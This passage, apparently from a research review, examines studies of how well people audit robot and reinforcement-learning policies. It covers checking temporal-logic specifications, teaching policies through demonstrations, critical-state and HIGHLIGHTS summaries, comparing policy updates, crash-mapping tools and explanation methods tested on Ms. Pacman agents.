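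The specifications had 43 to 97 symbols, compared with 17 to 49 in 2023. Hurley and colleagues wrote the operators as words, such as "always" and "eventually", but gave every condition in map coordinates. They avoided conditions on the distance to a red player because these would have made the task trivial. Participants had to work out from limits on X and Y whether the robot could be next to a red player. The owner of the cup-clearing arm has an easier rule to read, since □(d ≥ 0.5) is written in terms of distance.

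| Group | People | Gave up | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. All did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Hurley and colleagues say that accuracy of 60% to 70% would be unacceptable for most operational uses. The accuracies and times exclude people who gave up. The researchers separately analysed four more participants, who drew without feedback while describing their thinking aloud.

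The experiment was too small to show that drawing does not help. The group with feedback scored 5 percentage points higher than the group that only judged (95% confidence interval about −6 to +16 points). The researchers would have needed around 140 people per group to reliably detect a true difference of 5 points.

The exclusions may also have hidden part of a benefit from drawing with feedback. The researchers decided afterwards who had given up, mainly from how little time people spent, and removed 24% of the judging-only group but 6% of the group that drew with feedback. If the excluded people would have scored 50%, including them would widen the gap between the groups from 5 points to about 7. Feedback may have kept some people from giving up. Of the 14 participants who later said they were confused or frustrated, eight had drawn without feedback, five had only judged, and one had drawn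 with feedback.

Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. The groups total 55 people, including four who thought aloud. Excluding those four and the eight who gave up leaves 43 for the comparison, but the paper reports F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, and the 42 implies 45 people. (F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.) The F and p don't match either. An F of 0.0804 would give a p of about 0.92, while a p of 0.453 needs an F of about 0.81, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point. The rounded averages and standard deviations in the paper give an F of roughly 0.4. The July 2024 preprint has the same counts, F and p. None of these values is close to significance, so the discrepancies don't change the conclusion.

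### Understanding the rules and missing the loss

The drawings are more informative than the scores. Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories people drew broke their specification. Some people were off by one step on a time limit, some ignored part of the specification, and some drew a few meaningless squares. With feedback, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 drawings (21%), but people in that group could correct their mistakes and try again.

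Hurley and colleagues compared the unchecked drawings with the verdicts. When the specification was invalid, people drew a correct trajectory more often when their verdict was wrong than when it was right. Drawing a trajectory that satisfies 60 or 70 symbols of nested conditions requires understanding the rules at least well enough to follow them. The people who drew correctly but gave the wrong verdict understood what the robot was allowed to do in the cases they drew, but overlooked a permitted case in which it lost.

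The specification from the earlier example, which forbids Red A's square but omits Red B's, shows how this can happen. Only a quarter of the shortest permitted round trips avoid Red B. If a reader picked three of those trips at random, all three would win with probability (1/4)³, or less than 2%, so the reader would almost certainly find the fault. But a reader who expects to answer "valid" needs three wins and will look for them. Three trips along the bottom row, with small variations, satisfy the formula and win. A monitor would accept all three because they obey the specification.

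Drawing trajectories at random would not solve the problem in every case. If only one in a hundred permitted trajectories lost, three random ones would include a loss about 3% of the time. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing may have focused people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed.

The same result also casts doubt on some of the right answers. A reader could draw a path that runs into Red A and correctly answer "invalid" without having found Red B. The formula already forbids that path, so the drawing doesn't support the answer. Since right answers on invalid specifications came with satisfactory drawings less often, some participants without feedback probably got credit this way, and their 66% would then overstate how often they found the fault.

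On valid specifications the pattern reversed, and right answers more often came with correct drawings. The design of the task largely explains this. A valid specification permits no losing trajectory, so anyone who wrongly answered "invalid" could not have drawn one that satisfied it.

Because of this asymmetry, an organisation should treat "invalid" and "valid" verdicts differently. If a reviewer answers "invalid" and supplies a losing trajectory that a monitor accepts, anyone can replay it and confirm the fault. But three winning trajectories cannot confirm a "valid" verdict, just as clean rollouts cannot prove that a policy is safe.

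### Did the affirmation bias return?

Siu and colleagues had found that people tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. This bias did not clearly reappear in the 2024 experiment, where a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. However, this result does not show that the bias has gone. The paper reports overall accuracy instead of separate hit and false-alarm rates, so readers cannot calculate how inclined participants were to answer "valid". The drawing groups also had a reason to favor "invalid", because it required one drawing and "valid" required three.

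Accuracy rose from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024, but this does not show that people improved, because participants chose among three answers in 2023 and between two in 2024. They scored 12 points above random guessing in 2023 and 15 points above in 2024. The specifications and exclusions also differed.

Education, STEM experience and familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect on accuracy, though only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. In the judging-only group, people with more STEM experience tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.60), but this was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The correlation looked weaker in the drawing groups. Drawing may help people with little technical background, but the judging-only group had too few of them to test that.

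Drawing also did not clearly teach people when to doubt their answers. Confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group, although the group that drew without feedback came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.040, against a corrected threshold of 0.016). People with more STEM experience were more confident, and the correlation between experience and confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

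The experiment lasted one session. Hurley and colleagues point out that most of the strong results for active learning come from courses lasting a semester or longer, and recommend studies with several sessions.

### Teaching people what a robot will do

Another line of research teaches people a robot's policy through examples and tests instead of written rules. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a simulated delivery robot that balances avoiding mud against keeping its route short. Learners know which features affect the robot's choices and must infer how much each one counts.

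In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud. The learner can conclude that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves. In the next, avoiding the mud would take four extra moves, and the robot drives through it, so the penalty is at most that of four moves. In the robot's reward function, it equals the penalty for three moves.

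Each demonstration therefore rules out some beliefs about the robot. If w is the list of reward weights and μ counts how often each feature occurs along a path, then

w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

because the robot prefers the path it chose. The detour has two more moves and one less crossing of mud than the direct route, which gives 2w_move − w_mud ≥ 0. With w_move = −1, w_mud can be no higher than −2. The teaching program keeps a large set of possible beliefs that the learner might hold, and gives more weight to those that fit the demonstrations and the learner's answers. It uses them to choose the next example.

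After each lesson, the learner draws the robot's route on a new map. If the route is wrong, the program shows the correct one, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and keeps testing until the learner gets it right. Lee and colleagues compared this full loop with demonstrations alone, and with a partial loop that had tests and corrections but no further lessons. They analysed results from 204 people, and the typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups.

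People then predicted the robot's routes on maps they had not seen. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the predicted route earns than the best one. Average regret was 0.42 after demonstrations alone, 0.29 after the partial loop and 0.24 after the full loop. The 43% reduction from demonstrations alone to the full loop was significant, and most of it came from the harder of two tasks, in which the robot could pick up a skateboard. The partial loop did not differ significantly from either of the others. Although the full loop improved predictions, people's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups.

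This is better evidence for training than the drawing experiment provides, but it concerns a different skill. The learners predicted the best route on a given map, and nobody asked them whether the robot could ever do something unacceptable, though they had learned enough to answer. A robot that weighs mud against distance will cross the mud whenever the detour is long enough. If the mud stood for the space within half a metre of a person, a learner who understood the trade-off could conclude that the policy will violate the constraint on some maps. An auditor would want to know whether people draw that conclusion without prompting.

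### Learning from wrong examples

In the May 2025 thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan tried to improve this kind of teaching with a technique from mathematics lessons. Teachers show students a wrong solution and ask them to explain and correct it. In earlier classroom studies, the benefit often appeared only on a later test.

All participants saw the same demonstrations, and the program corrected any wrong answer by showing it beside the best route. The groups took different tests between lessons. The control group drew the route they expected on a new map. Another group drew it and explained their reasoning in writing. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained the right one. Narayan chose the wrong routes from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data, so that they would match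 real misunderstandings.

Of the study's 39 participants, 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. Neither technique significantly affected regret or the number of best routes people drew in either test. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations drew more best routes in the later test than in the first, while the control group drew fewer. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.59). Only 8 of the 13 people who had explained their own routes came back, compared with 12 of 14 controls, so the change may also reflect who returned. Narayan estimates that a proper test needs at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

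Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about trade-offs, for example saying that a recharging station was too far away to be worth the trip. These 15 generally predicted the robot's routes better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. This may be because such reasoning helps, or only because stronger learners reason that way.

Erroneous examples train people to recognise what the robot would not do, rather than to spot violations. If a specification or policy is unsafe, the robot would take the dangerous route. Someone could learn to reject every wrong route in Narayan's lessons and still accept a dangerous one because it is typical of the robot.

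### Practice with real feedback on mistakes

Two other studies measured improvement with practice, but neither tested whether people got better at finding unsafe rules. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used temporal-logic queries to describe behaviour they wanted to see from a simulated car. They improved during the task and found the system easier to use over time. A query could also constrain what the car did between the start and end of the behaviour. Such constraints are the most important part of a safety rule, but some participants did not understand them and mostly ignored them. In one question, every answer was plausible given the start and end, and people could identify the right one only by using the constraint.

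In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people supervised two simulated off-road vehicles. They took over when a vehicle needed help and corrected it when it marked the wrong object. Between two missions, an experimenter reviewed four events from the first and explained what the participant should have done. Some participants saw a replay with coloured highlights, some saw an ordinary screen recording, and some only heard a description.

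Performance improved in the second mission, with no significant difference between the three kinds of review. Since everyone had a review, the improvement may have come from the review or from having done a mission before. The score also combined time with correct decisions about objects, so people may have become faster without catching more of the vehicles' mistakes. Among people who started with poor awareness of the situation, awareness improved most with the highlighted replay.

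### Recruiting people who look for loopholes

Hurley and colleagues describe validation as a search for edge cases, meaning situations in which the robot meets the requirements but defeats their purpose. One participant searched for them by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the red players to catch it, then checking whether the rules would let it succeed. In the Red B example, this approach leads directly to the top row. It also works for liveness if one imagines a lazy robot that wants to waste all 30 steps. The paper does not report whether people who thought this way scored higher.

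The authors suggest training people to search for edge cases, or recruiting those who already do so at work, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. They tested neither idea. Both address the error seen in the drawings, where people could follow the rules but needed to look for a different kind of trajectory. Lawyers reviewing a contract look for what the other side could get away with, and software testers try to make programs fail. The poor results of formal-methods experts in 2023 are not evidence against recruiting such people, because knowing a notation is different from habitually looking for exceptions.

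However, the habit may not carry over. A lawyer knows from past disputes where contracts tend to go wrong, which is of little use with coordinates on a grid. Someone who works beside the cup-clearing arm might be a better choice, because they know people lean across the table to reach their cups. Hurley and colleagues also think people familiar with the task would be more useful participants, though testing them would require a more realistic task.

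Suspicious reviewers may also flag more specifications of every kind, including sound ones, which would raise their hit rate without making them better at distinguishing unsafe specifications from sound ones. Requiring reviewers to draw a losing trajectory that the specification permits guards against this, because a monitor can reject a false accusation. The monitor can't show whether a reviewer who found no loss searched in the right places, but a program that proposes borderline trajectories might help reviewers search.

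Comparing lawyers with the public would show whom to hire but not whether training works, because lawyers differ from other people in many ways besides training. To test training, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a large group to imagine a robot that wants to lose, and ask everyone in the group for a losing trajectory whenever they answer "invalid". The instruction takes a minute to give, whereas drawing three winning trajectories for every valid specification added about 20 minutes to a session of ten.

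## What do selected clips and maps of a robot's behaviour reveal?

Most learned policies have no written rule for people to check, so an auditor has to watch the robot at work, and there is far too much to watch.

If 1% of rollouts contain a violation, 50 rollouts picked at random include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Reaching 95% takes 299 rollouts, or about five hours of viewing if each lasts a minute. The auditor also has to notice the violation. An auditor with the 60% hit rate from the earlier example would need 498 rollouts for a 95% chance of flagging a real one.

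A policy summary is a small set of situations or clips chosen to convey how a policy behaves. A good summary greatly reduces how much people have to watch to find a violation. If one clip in five showed a violation, ten clips would include at least one with probability 89%. A program that could recognise violations would pick out the rollouts that contain them. Summaries matter most when nobody has stated the constraint precisely enough for a program to check, so clips have to be chosen by some other sign that a moment is worth watching.

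### Situations where the choice of action matters

One such sign is that the robot's next action makes a large difference to what follows. A car on an empty highway can drift slightly without consequence, but a car behind one that brakes hard has to slow down at once. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call situations like the hard braking critical states. They propose showing people how a policy acts in its critical states before they decide whether to use it and when to take over.

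They give two definitions. The first applies to policies that assign a probability to each action and then pick one at random. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. With four equally likely actions it is 2 bits, and with one action at 97% and the others at 1% each it is about 0.24 bits. A state s is critical if the entropy of the policy's choice there falls below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

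This works only if the policy acts randomly where the choice doesn't matter. A policy trained purely for reward may settle on one action everywhere, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness.

The second definition uses action values. The value Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of the total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then carries on as well as it can. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

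max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the robot has four possible actions. If their values are 10, 2, 1 and 3, the highest value is 6 above the average of 4, so the summary can include the state. If the values are 10, 9.5, 9 and 9.5, the highest is only 0.5 above the average, so the summary leaves the state out. Huang and colleagues found this definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

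### Dangers that the policy never learned

Both definitions depend on what the policy has learned, which is a serious weakness for auditing constraints. Suppose training never penalised the cup-clearing arm for coming close to people. When a person is seated beside the table, the shortest move goes right past them and has a value of 10, while three moves around them have values of 9.5, 9 and 9.5. The difference is only 0.5, so the summary omits the situation.

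If training had included a heavy penalty for getting close to people, the move past the person might be worth −50. The best action would then be worth 9.5 and the average −5.5, a difference of 15, which is large enough for the situation to appear in the summary. An auditor would therefore see the clip only if the arm had learned to keep its distance.

Huang and colleagues know about this problem and rely on the viewer to notice what is missing. In their example, a self-driving car's critical states include red lights and pedestrians on crosswalks. A passenger might notice that none of them shows a pedestrian crossing the road anywhere else, and be ready to take over if that happens. To notice this, the passenger must have a list of dangers in mind and compare it with the summary. A gap in the summary is also ambiguous, because the policy may have failed to learn about the danger or other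 situations may have filled the summary.

### What people concluded from critical states

In their first study, Huang and colleagues tested how people react to different faults in a summary. The 72 participants judged policies for the video game Pong. The researchers composed the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one fault in each. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, one showed a wrong action, and two included a state that wasn't critical, though the fault was milder in one of them. A sixth group saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95% of its games.

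People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). A missing critical state did not worsen these ratings, though with only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result resembles the one for the specification that omitted Red B's square, in that people reacted to a visible fault but had trouble with an omission.

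Participants also said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which they generally considered critical. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set said they would take over in the critical situations, even though they had seen the policy act correctly in similar ones. People who had seen a set with a missing or needless critical state tended to say this more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

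The second study used trained policies that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. A crashed about once every 700 time steps and B once every 640, but B failed in some simple traffic situations that A could handle. Telling the two apart by counting crashes would take over a million time steps with each policy.

To build each summary, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical 10% of states, grouped these into ten clusters of similar states and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Each of the 60 participants saw these critical states, a one-minute rollout or a set of random states, and judged both policies.

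Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also tended to favour the better policy, but this tendency did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.1). The evidence on taking control is weaker than the p-value suggests, because each person gave 14 answers and the analysis treated these as independent apart from allowing for some people being more willing to take over in general.

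People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy in the seven dangerous test situations. This is a mixed result for safety, because B fails in two of them. The summaries helped people tell which policy was worse, but also made them more willing to leave it in charge. The statistical test combines all seven situations, so it doesn't show whether people would have stepped in during the two where B fails. Participants were also answering a questionnaire, which is easier than taking over from a moving vehicle.

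### Clips of important moments

A single moment can be hard to interpret without seeing what led up to it, so *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) builds summaries from short clips. It measures a state's importance by subtracting the value of the worst action in that state from the value of the best. The two measures can disagree, as the last row here shows.

| Values of the four actions | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
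|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10, 9.5, 9, 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

In the last row, three moves are harmless and one is disastrous, such as when an arm works beside a person and only one direction leads to a collision. Best-minus-worst gives this state the highest score of the three. But a robot with hundreds of actions nearly always has some terrible option it would never choose, so almost every state would score highly. Amir and Amir acknowledge this limitation.

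The program runs 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 steps. When it finds a moment more important than the least important clip, it replaces that clip. The five clips can show nearly the same thing, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary. The new clip replaces that one only if it is more important, which leaves room for less important but different situations.

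Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three policies that play a version of Pac-Man, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people saw summaries of two policies at a time and chose which policy should play for them, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, which would raise a 60% success rate to 78%. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips.

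Clips from the start of the game worked worst, although they show what a person would see by watching until time ran out. HIGHLIGHTS had an odds ratio of 12.09 relative to them. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the strongest policy with the weakest, which should have been the easiest choice. Judging by participants' comments, the strongest policy seemed to take more risks early on, and people mistook this for poor play.

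People's confidence did not reliably rise with their accuracy. In one comparison, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

These experiments tested whether people could pick the better player, not whether they could find violations. When comparing the two weaker policies, participants often mentioned a clip that showed the weakest policy being caught by a ghost. If being caught counted as a violation, that clip would prove that the policy can commit one, but it couldn't be used to estimate how often, because the program chose the clip for its importance. Similarly, five selected clips with no violations can't be used in the earlier formula for the violation rate, which assumes a random sample. An auditor who wants both to find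 violations and to put an upper bound on their likely rate needs selected clips as well as random rollouts.

HIGHLIGHTS also has the same weakness as critical states, because it relies on the policy's own value estimates. Amir and Amir warn that a poor policy may give low importance to states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the estimates of several policies. That would help with the cup-clearing arm only if at least one of the policies had learned to avoid people.

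### Predicting what the clips leave out

To judge a policy from a summary, people have to predict what the policy will do in situations they haven't seen. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested 147 people on this. Each person studied a summary, then predicted the policy's action in nine new situations.

In one task, the policy chose between combinations of two drugs for a simulated patient, whose test results appeared as bar charts. In the other, it moved across a grid of coloured tiles that carried different rewards. The researchers made two kinds of summary for each task. One suited people who predict behaviour by finding a similar example, and the other suited people who first work out the policy's goal.

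In the drug task, 78% of participants said they looked for similar examples. They predicted 45% of the actions correctly with the summary made for that approach and 33% with the other summary, against 25% for guessing. In the grid task, people got 38% and 37% right with the two summaries, against 20% for guessing. Computer models that used the same summaries in the intended way scored between 67% and 100% on the same test situations, so the examples contained much more information than people got out of them.

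On the grid, people who described working out the policy's goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described matching examples. Lage and colleagues did not assign people to either approach, so the first group may have understood the task better. For an auditor, though, accuracy on typical situations matters less than recognising the rare one in which the robot does something unacceptable, and they did not test whether people could do this.

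A program can also do the generalising. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, gave a language model written descriptions of 50 episodes and asked it to summarise the policy's behaviour in text. In their study of 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the policy. But when people had to match a summary to one of three short videos, accuracy did not differ significantly between those given text and those given clips on any of the three questions, though the text group was significantly more confident on one.

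The text for a policy that crosses a room with lava described the policy as consistently avoiding lava. An auditor would want this kind of conclusion, but its reliability depends on the episodes it is based on. A rare violation may well be absent from 50 episodes, in which case the language model would have no evidence of it. The model can also produce false claims. All three experts who checked another summary rejected its claim that the policy frequently checks for walls.

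### Comparing a policy before and after an update

Engineers often retrain a policy after a first audit, and someone then has to judge whether the new version is worse. Separate summaries of the two versions may not reveal this. As *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out, the most important states for one policy are likely to be important for the other. If both policies act alike in those states, their summaries look similar even when one policy is much worse overall.

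Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, showed people an old policy and its proposed replacement side by side, in a situation chosen to bring out the difference. Participants trained a simulated character that collected coloured balls on a grid with lava tiles. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the character and corrected its moves. A program then searched a small bank of trained policies and proposed the one that best matched the corrections. After seeing both policies, the participant accepted or rejected the change. The researchers had told participants that updates could make the policy worse.

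One group saw both policies on the board where its members had given their corrections. Another saw the policies on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. The researchers analysed results from 280 people and counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the better average score over 18 boards.

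When an update made the policy worse, people who saw the most contrasting board rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board (p = 0.0002). The second figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing. An update chosen to match someone's corrections on one board may well look good there and fail elsewhere. In the control group, updates improved the score on the original board in 74% of cases but improved the average score in only 65%.

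The groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings between 4.61 and 4.98 and no significant differences. People also thought the original board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the behaviour. An organisation that chose its audit display by asking users which they liked could easily pick the one with which people let 58% of harmful updates through.

The most contrasting board can still mislead. An update that gains 10 points on one board and loses 1 on each of the other 17 lowers the average by about 0.4 points, but the most contrasting board shows only the 10-point gain. This may explain why people accepted some of the harmful updates.

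A larger problem for constraints is that "worse" here meant a lower total score. Reaching a blue ball earned 4 points and stepping into lava lost 3, so a policy that crossed one lava tile to reach a blue ball gained a point, minus a small penalty for each step. If lava represented the space around a person, the study could count an update that caused more violations as an improvement. Choosing the board where the two policies differ most in their number of violations would fix this, provided a program can count them. If both policies come equally close to the person, no comparison between them will draw attention to how close they come.

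### Mapping crashes and near-crashes

Clips show a few moments in detail, while a map can show where trouble occurs across many rollouts. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues tested such a map for a policy that drives a car through simulated streets. The streets have other moving cars and patches of ice, sand and broken surface that can make the car slide, stall or slow down.

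The researchers rate a situation by D, the number of steps until a collision if neither vehicle changes its velocity, so a crash has D = 0. Each position on the map has four rings, one each for D = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with crashes in the centre. The colour of a ring shows how many situations at that position had that value of D. The user can click on a position to list its situations, filter them by whether the car crashed, and open a full trajectory with arrows for speed and acceleration.

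The same measure would work for the cup-clearing arm's distance limit. The earlier reading of 0.8 m would have D = 1, because the gripper was one reading away from breaking the limit, and the reading of 0.4 m would have D = 0. The calculation uses measured positions and speeds instead of the policy's estimates, so it detects the danger even if the policy has learned nothing about it, but someone must first decide that distance to people matters.

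Looking for near-misses also makes better use of limited rollouts. If near-misses occur in 10% of rollouts and violations in 1%, a set of 50 rollouts has a 99.5% chance of including at least one near-miss, but only a 39% chance of including a violation. An auditor can then examine how the robot avoided a violation, and whether it did so through its own action or by luck.

Gros and colleagues had 68 students use either the full tool or a simpler display of the trajectories that lacked the map, speeds and highlighted dangers. In the first part, everyone classified the same seven situations, for example as an avoidable accident or a near-crash that ended well by luck. Students with the full tool did better on most questions, but no difference was significant (p-values from 0.08 to 1.00). The paper's introduction nevertheless presents better classification as a finding.

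In the second part, students had 30 minutes to find one example of each of seven types of situation and explain why it fitted. Those with the tool found about 15% more correct examples and correctly explained 90% of the ones they found, which the paper describes as a 22% improvement. Both differences were significant at the 99% level, with a medium effect for correct examples and a large one for correctly explained examples. The tool therefore helped most clearly with searching through many rollouts, the part of an audit for which random viewing works worst.

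The researchers designed the tool for experts who decide whether a policy is safe enough to use, but the students did not have to make that decision. The map's colours could also mislead such an expert, because they show the number of dangerous situations at each position without dividing by how often the car went there. A busy junction can therefore look worse than a rarely visited corner where the car nearly always has trouble. Using the map for a robot arm would be harder still, because the arm's elbow can be in quite different positions when its gripper is in the same place.

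### Seeing constraints in the room

Augmented reality shows computer graphics over a person's view of the real world, usually through a headset. In *Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration*, Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues use it to display a robot arm's constraints and planned positions where they apply. A person teaches the arm by demonstration and adds constraints, such as keeping a cup upright or staying a certain distance from an object. If the person changes a constraint after seeing the display, the system relearns the skill and shows the new path. *ARC-LfD*, a later paper on the system, presents it as a way for beginners to maintain and adapt a robot's skills when the task or surroundings change.

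This display could make some specifications easier to validate. The owner of the cup-clearing arm could see the half-metre boundary around a chair, rather than working from coordinates as Hurley and colleagues' participants did, and notice that a kettle held in the gripper would stick out across it. The display would not reveal a constraint that nobody had entered. If only one of the two chairs had been entered, the other would have no boundary around it.

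In *Interactive Constrained Learning from Demonstration Using Visual Robot Behavior Counterfactuals*, Mueller, Tabrez and Hayes propose adding "what if" paths that show a person how the arm would move with a constraint changed or removed. If removing a distance limit leaves the path unchanged, the limit makes no difference in that layout, so the person has not yet seen it tested. Green and red markers would show whether the movement is likely to succeed, for instance whether the contents of a cup would land in a bowl.

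There is much less evidence for these displays than for clips or maps. Mueller and colleagues describe a planned study but report no results. Four groups would use different interfaces, from an ordinary tablet interface to the full set of displays, and judge whether a changed constraint lets the arm complete its task. The tasks are pouring, placing a lid and putting an object into a compartment. Most of the planned measures are ratings of trust, usefulness and understanding, which have often failed to match performance in other studies.

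The system can draw the arm's path in advance because the arm stores its skill as a sequence of positions, called keyframes. A neural network that computes each movement from the latest camera image has no stored path to draw. Someone would have to simulate its movements, and the resulting path would hold only for the simulated scene. Even for the arm, the existing interface shows only the keyframes, and Mueller and colleagues want to add animation of the movement between them. Without that animation, a person could approve a path whose keyframes all lie outside the half-metre boundary even though the gripper crosses it between keyframes.

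## Do explanations of an agent's decisions help people find its faults?

A clip can show the cup-clearing arm swinging wide around an occupied chair, but not why. The arm may be avoiding the person or only the chair, in which case it will not make room when the person stands up. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to give people the reasons for such behavior. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a reward, and the field's papers call the trained program an agent, whether it drives a car or plays a video game. Most of their experiments with people use games or simple simulations.

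### What each explanation puts on the screen

A saliency map is a picture of the scene that highlights whatever most influenced the agent's next action. For the cup-clearing arm, it might highlight the person's hand, but it could do so whether the arm avoids hands or reaches for them. Some maps are also unreliable. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which some saliency methods gave the same results after the testers had scrambled the model's parameters or the labels it learned from, so those maps can't depend much on what the model learned.

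A counterfactual state is a picture of the scene, changed just enough that the agent would have acted differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. In the altered picture, a nearby ghost is gone and the agent takes that route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

A counterfactual state may not show how an agent could have avoided a failure. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, describe a car that would not have crashed in the left lane but could not have moved there because another vehicle was in the way. Their program instead looks for a counterfactual action sequence, in which changes to the car's last five actions would have prevented the crash. It prefers a few small, recent changes that still work if the other cars behave differently. It found at least one such sequence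 for 89% of crashes.

Some explanations describe what the agent is about to do. The simplest is a sentence naming its next action. Another is a chart with accompanying text that shows the rewards the agent predicts for each of the next 40 steps. A program can also find a similar moment in the agent's training and play a video of what the agent did next.

Query tools answer users' questions about an agent's decisions. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes one that answers "Why this action?", "Why not that one?" and "When does the agent do this?" The tool fits a decision tree to the policy and reports which features of the situation lead the tree to the action. The tree only approximates the policy, and the two may differ in unusual situations, which are the ones an auditor is most likely to ask about. Another kind of query tool returns recorded clips that match the user's description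 of a situation.

### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four of these explanations on the same task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. The first earned a point for every dot it ate, and the second earned a point for every energy pill it ate and every ghost it caught. The third earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for each time step it stayed alive, so its best course was to die quickly.

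For each question, the 100 participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions with each kind of explanation. They rated their confidence after each question, and after each set of four they rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
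|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar past episode | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video was the only explanation with which people clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing for every goal. Of the 100 participants, 44 got at least three of the four video questions right, while no more than nine did that well with any other explanation. The best participant got nine of all 16 questions right.

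People often thought the agent that was trying to die had an ordinary goal. Even with the video, only 45 of about 100 answers were correct. In another 28, people said it was hunting pills and ghosts, and in 21 they said it was trying to survive. With the saliency map, the most common answer was that it wanted to eat dots.

People shown predicted rewards identified this agent more often, in 50.5% of answers. Only its reward was ever negative, so a minus sign on the chart was enough to identify it. With the same chart, people identified the other three agents in about 30% of answers on average. A chart like this could help an auditor find a policy that continues with an action despite predicting a penalty. But, like critical states, it would not reveal any danger that training never penalised.

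When people saw a description of the next action, they identified the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for about 32% of the other agents. They were therefore poor at telling it apart from the others (d′ = 0.37). Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. This resembles the affirmation bias in the studies of written rules, but it can't fully explain the results, because people chose the sensible goal of hunting pills and ghosts even less often than dying.

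Participants rated the description of the next action almost as helpful as the video, but with the description they did little better than guessing, and their very confident answers were right 20.8% of the time. They rated the predicted rewards least helpful, although these led to the second-highest accuracy. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where very confident answers were right 60.3% of the time and unconfident ones 31.2%.

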